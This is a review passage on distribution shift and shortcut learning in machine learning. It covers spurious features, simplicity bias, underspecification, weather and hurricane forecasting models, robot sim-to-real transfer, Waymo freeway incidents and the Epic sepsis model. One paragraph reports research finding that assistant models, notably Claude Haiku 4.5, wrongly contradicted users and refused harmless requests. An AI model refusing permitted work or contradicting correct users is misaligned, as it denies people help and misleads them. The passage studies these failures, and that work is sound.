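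Consider an invented example in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. A shape feature is positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Some typical pictures show unclear animals, with shape values of only ±0.2, but the exceptions all have shape values of at least 1 in magnitude. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every cow in the training set a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. Using shape alone requires a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background also meet the requirement, and their combined size is only $\sqrt{1.67^2+0.67^2}\approx 1.8$, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. An unclear cow on grass scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, but the same cow on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 ≈ −0.33, so the classifier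 labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest core-feature weights that handle all the training cases, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that handle just the minority that break the correlation. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1.$$

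As the minority shrinks, $w_{\min}$ becomes small relative to $w_{\text{all}}$ and the lower bound rises towards 1. Reversing the spurious feature changes the score by twice its weight, so any weight above 0.5 is enough to misclassify a typical case whose score was exactly 1. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, the upper bound falls to zero and the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

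The frequency of the exceptions also matters, even if they are no easier to classify than the typical cases. This effect, called statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps. Suppose all the animals are equally clear, so the max-margin solution ignores the background. At the start of training, every picture has about the same loss and affects the weights about equally. If the background matches the animal in 95 percent of pictures, its weight initially grows 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times as fast as the weight on shape. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the classifier fits the data, so the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

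To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of an image set and added a marker that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They trained control networks on both copies, then duplicated the images in the agreeing copy until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates contain no new images, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the marker than the control networks did. This happened with handwritten digits and small photographs. The theorems cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks. For those tasks, they also show that a classifier does not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

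Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether a different training objective would reduce reliance on shortcuts. A standard classifier predicts the label from the image. Once a shortcut lets it fit most cases confidently, the loss on those cases is close to zero, so they do little to make it learn the core features. Li and colleagues instead trained models to represent the whole input given each label, then used Bayes' rule to choose a label. These models cannot reach a low loss by representing only the background.

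This approach raised accuracy from 78.3 to 90.8 percent on tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. On a dataset of online comments, it raised accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst from 53.3 to 61.4 percent, but accuracy on ordinary test comments fell from 90.6 to 79.8 percent. The results suggest that the training objective contributes to shortcut learning, though the two kinds of model also had different architectures, which may explain part of the difference.

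### Simplicity bias

Neural networks also tend to learn simple features first, and sometimes only those. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A feature is very simple if one cut-off separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate along its range, so that several cut-offs are needed.

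Shah and colleagues trained four well-known kinds of network to separate pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car from pictures of a handwritten 1 above a truck. They then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. One of the networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from, so it could have used them. But the digits were slightly more predictive than the vehicles, so this experiment alone can't show that the networks relied on the digits because they were simpler.

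An experiment with artificial data ruled out that explanation. The best rule using the simple feature was right 95 percent of the time, while several complex features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of cases reached 100 percent. The original networks had used the less accurate feature, whereas in the two-cue example the model uses the marker because it is more accurate in training.

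Simplicity bias explains why models learn spurious features only if those features are usually simpler than core ones. A metal token is plausibly simpler than a faint shadow in a lung, but the pattern need not hold everywhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. They then established the bias more rigorously, but for a very small class of networks. Simplicity bias is therefore a well-supported tendency, but its importance in any particular medical or social dataset is uncertain.

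### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data give no reason to prefer one feature over another, as with the pictures of stars and moons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

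A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 a day with $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$, and also with $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$, so early case counts fit both versions equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 23 percent in the first version and 40 percent in the second. More precise counts from the same early period would barely help distinguish them.

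D'Amour and colleagues tested for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

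They found a similar pattern in ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more across the networks on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. In a language task, the correlation between a model's judgements of sentences about occupations and the proportion of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models. High accuracy did not require relying strongly on gender, since the two were only weakly related.

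Underspecification differs from the two-cue problem, which D'Amour and colleagues would call structural. In the two-cue problem, any model that does as well as possible on the training data must follow the marker, so retraining with another seed won't help and avoiding the marker lowers training accuracy. In an underspecified problem, some equally accurate models may rely on the core feature. A developer can choose one of them without losing accuracy, but needs a test that distinguishes them from the others.

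### Whether scale and pretraining remove the problem

Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for the task. Pretraining often reduces reliance on spurious features. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that larger models and more pretraining images both improved robustness. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, improved how networks represented core features on many image datasets.

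*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretraining makes language models more robust because it helps them generalise from minority examples, the few training cases that break the spurious correlation. This suggests that pretraining would help little if the dataset had no such cases. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) likewise argues that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but cannot correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

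The two-cue example shows why both findings can be true. If pretraining made the core cue right 97 percent of the time, the best predictor would rely on it instead of the marker, even on the training data. But if the scan contains only enough information to be right 80 percent of the time, the marker remains the more accurate cue on the training data, even with a better model of scans.

Underspecification also persisted in a larger pretrained model. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of an image network pretrained on some 300 million images. On very low-contrast photographs, the copies were much more robust on average, with 46.2 percent accuracy compared with 9.1 percent for the smaller networks. But the result of a particular training run was no more predictable. The standard deviation between copies was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller networks.

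### Spurious features in language models

In language, a spurious feature can be the grammatical pattern of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on factual statements. They gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. Statements about a person's country, for example, always had one sequence of parts of speech, and statements about musical genre had another. They then tested the models on the same facts, using the pattern of a different kind of fact.

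| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Paraphrase of usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% |

Larger models handled rewording within a subject much better than smaller models did, but they did not improve in the same way when a question used another subject's pattern. The models in this table had also received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, but the problem remained. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites but kept the usual pattern, the models still gave the original answer at least 90 percent of the time. However, the fine-tuning data linked each subject to a single pattern without exception, which makes the test harder than most real datasets would. The experiment therefore shows that scale does not overcome a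 perfect correlation in the fine-tuning data.

Evidence about existing models is less clear. When reworded prompts asked whether a tweet was positive or negative, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 69 percent accurate on familiar patterns and 36 percent accurate on others. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85 to 48 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop. However, Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so accuracy was likely to be lower on the other patterns regardless of grammar. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these data, and they did not test reasoning models.

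*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar failures in models that were current in late 2025. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, such as one for writing code and another for correcting false claims. Each dataset has its own incidental style, which can become a cue for the behaviour that dataset trains. When a user asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the right answer.

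Murray and colleagues built an automated search that combined features of prompts and concentrated on the combinations that produced failures. Of the final 75 prompts selected for each model, 52 percent produced an unwarranted contradiction from Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 percent from GPT-5.1, 12 percent from Gemini 3 and 9 percent from Claude Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. Most of the failures persisted at substantial rates when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they were not just accidents of wording.

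Opus 4.5, the more capable model, contradicted users and refused harmless requests much less often than Haiku 4.5, but it was slightly more likely to use code unnecessarily and more often focused on a technical problem while ignoring a user's distress. Murray and colleagues could trace many failures of Tülu 3, an open model, to particular patterns in its published training data. The commercial models' training data are not public, so that explanation remains an inference for them.

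### Spurious features in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images can also perform well in general but fail in specific cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 spurious patterns from questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. For example, a model says it is raining when the image shows a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. Fifteen models scored 15 to 38 percent on these questions, below the 41 percent expected from guessing, but 64 to 85 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

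The way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates the weakness, because GPT-4o's own score was bound to be low and other models may share its errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a related objection to an earlier benchmark of animals on unusual backgrounds, which sorted images into easy and hard sets by one type of model's accuracy. The difference between such sets may reflect how hard the images are in general as well as their backgrounds.

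Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by generating new images with and without each misleading feature, and keeping only patterns where the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51 percent on the new images with the feature. Larger models again did not reliably do better. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 38 percent on these images, while the 11-billion version scored 43 percent.

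Fine-tuning on counterexamples worked much better. Training a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on generated images with misleading features raised its accuracy from 35 to 78 percent on patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. The model had apparently learned something more general than a list of shortcuts to avoid. But its overall performance fell by 14 percent, which suggests some of those shortcuts had helped it answer ordinary questions correctly.

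## Changes in the physical setting

A model's inputs are measurements from a camera, scanner, or other instrument. A physical change can cause errors by altering those measurements or what they mean. The change may be in the instrument, the surroundings, the conditions the model encounters, or the machine it controls.

### The sensor

Pathologists stain tissue to make cells visible under a microscope. Laboratories prepare and apply the stains differently, so the same kind of tumour can look darker or pinker at one hospital than at another. A network that learned to recognise tumours in one laboratory's colours may mislabel tumours stained by another.

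Camelyon17 is a standard dataset for studying this problem. A network has to decide whether an image of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Li and colleagues used this dataset to test their generative classifiers. In their tests, standard networks were 95.2 percent accurate on new images from the first three hospitals but 78.3 percent accurate on images from the fourth, so the error rate more than quadrupled. Li and colleagues suggest that staining and sample collection may have supplied spurious features, though differences between the hospitals' patients could explain part of the drop.

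*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies that tested CT or MRI models on both internal and external data. AUROC fell by a median of only about 0.03 on the external data. The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81 percent did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

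A shift can increase one kind of error without increasing the other. In the newer review, one model that looks for fractures in CT scans of the neck had about the same sensitivity on internal and external data (85 and 86 percent), but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent. This means that false alarms rose from 6 to 30 for every 100 patients without a fracture. The external patients were older, so the increase could be due to age-related changes in the spine or to differences in the scans. Researchers would have to scan the same patients on both machines to separate the two causes.

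### Background and lighting

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background, and each site has its own mix of species. A network trained on these pictures can therefore reduce its training error by associating a particular bush with coyotes, but that association doesn't help it identify coyotes at a site without that bush.

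Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how a change of location affects animal recognition, using 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the sites, then tested them on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites. Some networks received the whole image, and others received only the part inside a box around the animal.

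| Share of animals misclassified | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19% | 41% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites as at sites used in training. A crop keeps some background and other differences between sites, such as the camera's angle and whether it uses infrared light or a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of test pictures, so label shift probably doesn't explain the gap.

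More pictures from the same sites would not have closed the accuracy gap between training sites and new sites. Training networks on all the cropped images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that a much larger number would help.

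Finding the animals transferred to new sites much better than naming them. When a detector could use the whole burst of pictures from each trigger, it scored about 85 percent on a standard measure of precision at both old and new sites. In the bird-outlining networks of Achara and colleagues, a spurious background likewise affected the label much more than the outline. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) applies this difference by combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Local labels are also necessary because a new region may have species that were absent from the training data, and a classifier cannot name species it wasn't trained on.

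Lighting can also prevent a model from giving any answer. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues studied a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand took the photographs through the patient's pupil, which opens wider in the dark, but most of the clinics had no room they could darken for screening. In a bright room the pupil stays small, less light reaches the retina, and parts of the photograph come out dark or blurred, which can leave the system unable to give a result.

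The developers had designed the system to reject poor images to reduce wrong diagnoses. It rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 images from its first six months of use. Patients without a usable image had to see a specialist, often at another site, even if their eyes were healthy. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure based only on accepted images leaves out these patients. If a system accepts 79 percent of images and is right about 90 percent of those, it gives a correct answer for only 71 percent of all images.

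### Weather beyond the historical record

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the movement of air and heat, and these equations still hold on a record-breaking day. Learned weather models instead find patterns in past weather. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines decades of observations with a physics model. If a storm is stronger than any in that record, these learned models have no comparable case to learn from.

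Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately left strong storms out of a weather model's training data. They trained several versions of the model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another excluded all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes, and others excluded these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

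The version of Sun and colleagues' weather model that was trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. It was about as accurate on global weather as the other versions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the gap in its training data. The results were more promising when they removed strong storms from only one region, because the model could apply some of what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Weather that is new to one region may therefore still resemble weather in the training data.

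*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing learned models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on real records for heat, cold and wind. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors were also larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that the models cannot extrapolate well.

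Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that errors would grow in this way even if the forecasts were ideal. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The best forecast by squared error is 40°C. If the old record is 41°C, days that reach 42 or 44°C break it, and the forecast for those days is 3 degrees too low on average. Only days that reach 44°C beat the record by more than 2 degrees, and the forecast for those days is 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though 40°C is the best single forecast.

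This objection weakens the evidence for a general failure but doesn't show that learned models can predict records. A better test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Two papers from October 2026 compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The physics ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of records this way, depending on how far ahead it forecast, while the two learned ensembles missed 9 to 21 percent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16 percent, so the bias in its raw forecasts was largely correctable. But the corrected ensemble still did worse than the learned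 ones on scores that also penalise false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, whose training data ended between 2018 and 2021. They scored every forecast, including those for days without a record, so that a model could not improve its score by always predicting extremes. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics ensemble on heat records and 34 to 41 percent better on cold records. Three of them scored 16 to 19 percent better on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29 percent worse.

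The advantage of the learned ensembles rose to between 55 and 62 percent for heat far beyond the old records. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, so it is weaker evidence of good extrapolation than it appears. The physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The heat occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and in those cases Google's WeatherNext 2 forecasts were 18 percent worse than the physics ensemble's.

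The comparison also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5, which all four learned ensembles had trained on. When the researchers used ECMWF's operational data instead, three of the four generally did worse than the physics ensemble at predicting heat above the old record, although most regained an advantage at more extreme temperatures. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the operational data. Wessel and colleagues checked their results against weather stations and found the same ranking. That check gives the learned ensembles stronger support, because station readings don't come from a model that shares their training data.

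These results are compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. A record temperature for one town in March may be ordinary somewhere else, and a model trained on the whole world may have learned from similar days there. The ensemble tests show that learned models can forecast many local records, but they cover only one year and don't show what would happen in conditions without precedent anywhere.

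### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Learned models have been much better at forecasting a hurricane's path than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested forecasts of tropical cyclones from several recent seasons. For about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the reference data.

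The training data may explain part of this weakness. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, so a model can match it closely and still predict winds that are too weak. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned both models on operational data with stronger winds, but the range of wind strengths the models predicted stayed close to ERA5's.

The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in June 2025. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It identified the system that became Hurricane Isaias as a possible cyclone a week before the storm formed.

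Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models initially predicted that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, though it predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blend of models. This fits the pattern that Chalumeau and colleagues found.

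Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 storm, and the historical record contains many stronger ones. Its path was hard to forecast, so the models' success is good evidence that they are useful to forecasters, but it is weak evidence that they can extrapolate to storms unlike any on record. Forecasters also check the models against live observations from aircraft and satellites, and they blend several models because any one of them can change its prediction sharply between updates.

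### Robots and changed surroundings

A robot policy is a model that converts camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Its mistakes affect what the camera records next, whereas a weather model's mistakes don't affect the weather. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction and learn largely from recorded demonstrations.

Moving a robot's camera can cause errors. If someone turns the camera by 5 degrees, an object a metre away appears to shift by about 9 centimetres. A policy that has learned to link positions in the image to arm movements may then reach for the wrong place and miss a cup.

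Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, which extends a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They varied the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to factors such as the camera angle or starting position reduced the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further tests suggested this was because the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

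*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger drop. Success rates above 90 percent on the standard tasks fell to zero when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The policies kept making grasping movements even when the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. On the standard benchmark, the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements. Both studies used simulated robots, so the size of the drop may differ on real ones, but they show that a high score on the standard tasks is poor evidence of robustness.

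Errors can also accumulate. When a policy makes a small mistake, the arm ends up in a position that the demonstrations may not include, which makes another mistake more likely. Suppose a policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it is on a familiar path. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every step after leaving that path. The expected number of mistakes in a task of $T$ steps is then

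$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake per step and 100 steps, this gives about 4.9 mistakes. If each mistake left the later steps unaffected, the expected number would be only 0.1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can grow with the square of a task's length in this way. A policy that has learned to recover from mistakes can do much better, so demonstrations that include recoveries are especially useful.

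### From simulation to reality

Training on real robots is slow and can damage them, so developers often train policies in simulation and then use them on physical machines. This simulation-to-reality transfer involves a distribution shift because simulated images look different from real ones and the simulated body responds differently to commands.

One common remedy is domain randomisation. The developer varies the simulator's settings, such as friction, weight, lighting and camera position, and trains the policy to work across all of them. If $\xi$ stands for a combination of settings and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution that the developer chose, training looks for the policy $f$ that minimises

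$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[L(f,\xi)\right].$$

Researchers hope that the real world will resemble one of the many simulated ones. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used only simulated images with random textures to train a network to locate objects. Although none of the simulated scenes looked realistic, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

Varying a simulator's settings during training protects against a difference between simulation and reality only if the variations reproduce the effects of that difference. If the developer varies friction between two values and the real floor is more slippery than either, the policy has not been trained on a similar floor. A wider range would solve that problem. But if the simulator omits something altogether, widening the ranges of its existing settings may not be enough. For example, suppose a simulated arm responds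 to commands instantly while the real arm takes 50 milliseconds. At half a metre per second, the real arm travels 2.5 centimetres before a command to stop takes effect. Varying the friction or the colour of the table would not teach the policy to allow for this delay.

Randomisation can still help with an unplanned change that has similar effects to a planned one. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, varying many physical and visual properties. The real hand could continue when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together, although training had included neither change. A glove mainly alters friction and the shape of the fingers, so a policy that had learned to adapt to varied physics could plausibly cope with it.

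Randomising everything as widely as possible also has drawbacks. Training takes longer, and a policy that must work on both ice and rubber may move too cautiously on an ordinary floor. Developers therefore have to guess which differences matter, and they can find out what they missed only by testing on the real machine.

Zhang and colleagues hope to use simulation in a similar way for weather. KIT (2026), the German research university that took part in their study, lists simulated extreme events as a possible addition to the training data for learned models. This could fill the kind of gap that Sun and colleagues created, but the model would also learn any errors in how the simulator represents extremes.

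### Driverless cars at a construction closure

Roadworks can change a familiar road overnight. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its taxis running on city streets. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

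Waymo had already made corrections and paused freeway rides until late July because of similar incidents in May. The department said the cars kept entering active construction zones despite those changes. Its findings don't establish a technical cause, so calling this distribution shift would be speculation. The cars may have failed to recognise an unusual closure, which would fit distribution shift, or they may have recognised it and planned the wrong route.

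Overall, Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on roughly 50 million driverless miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35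 percent lower in San Francisco. These differences may reflect how well the cars drive in each city, how often humans crash there, or both.

A model can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction closure, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash on such a mile as on any other. The closures would raise its overall crash rate by only about 1 percent.

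## Moving a model between populations and institutions

Two hospitals can install the same software and get very different results. They may treat different kinds of patients, and their staff may record the same event differently or at a different time. The outcome that the model predicts may not mean the same thing at a hospital as it did in the developer's data. An alert that prompts treatment at one hospital may only repeat what staff at another already know.

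All four differences affected the Epic Sepsis Model, probably the best-studied case of a model that moved between institutions. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts staff.

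Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied no training data. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had the condition.

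### What counts as sepsis

The two tests measured different outcomes, so this gap may not be due to Michigan's patients. No single diagnostic test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it from the records. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

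Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They evaluated one model on the same 77,582 stays at one hospital and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
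| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The developer's range lies between the first two rows, so a difference in timing could in principle produce the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's without any difference in patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports published AUROCs for version 1 of 0.47, the last row of this table, to 0.83. A study at another hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had done, also found 0.83. This is only one study, but it suggests that Epic's figure was fair for the way Epic evaluated the model, and that this kind of evaluation is of little use to a doctor.

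The definition also matters for the newer version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, and scored the same predictions against three common definitions. Sepsis was present in 2.9 percent of visits and the AUROC was 0.89 under the definition usual in clinical research. The figures were 1.2 percent and 0.94 under a definition based on hospital quality reporting rules, and 2.0 percent and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

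The model did not score highest on the research definition, even though it was trained on that definition. The median onset of sepsis also differs between definitions, from 1.7 hours after arrival under the surveillance definition to 5.8 hours under the quality-reporting rules. A later onset gives the model more data, which may explain part of the difference in scores. A change of definition is a form of concept shift, so a hospital that compares its own AUROC with a published one first has to check that both use the same definition of sepsis.

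### Antibiotics as a predictor

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so an order is a strong sign of sepsis, but an alert that depends on it comes after the doctor already suspects the condition. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

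Such an input also transfers badly, because hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe. Suppose 5 percent of the patients at each of two hospitals have sepsis, and doctors at both order antibiotics early for 80 percent of them. Doctors also order early antibiotics for 10 percent of patients without sepsis at the first hospital and 25 percent at the second. A patient with an early antibiotic order then has a 30 percent chance of sepsis at the first hospital but only a 14 percent chance at the second. As in the earlier example of the dementia drug, only the prescribing differs, not the disease.

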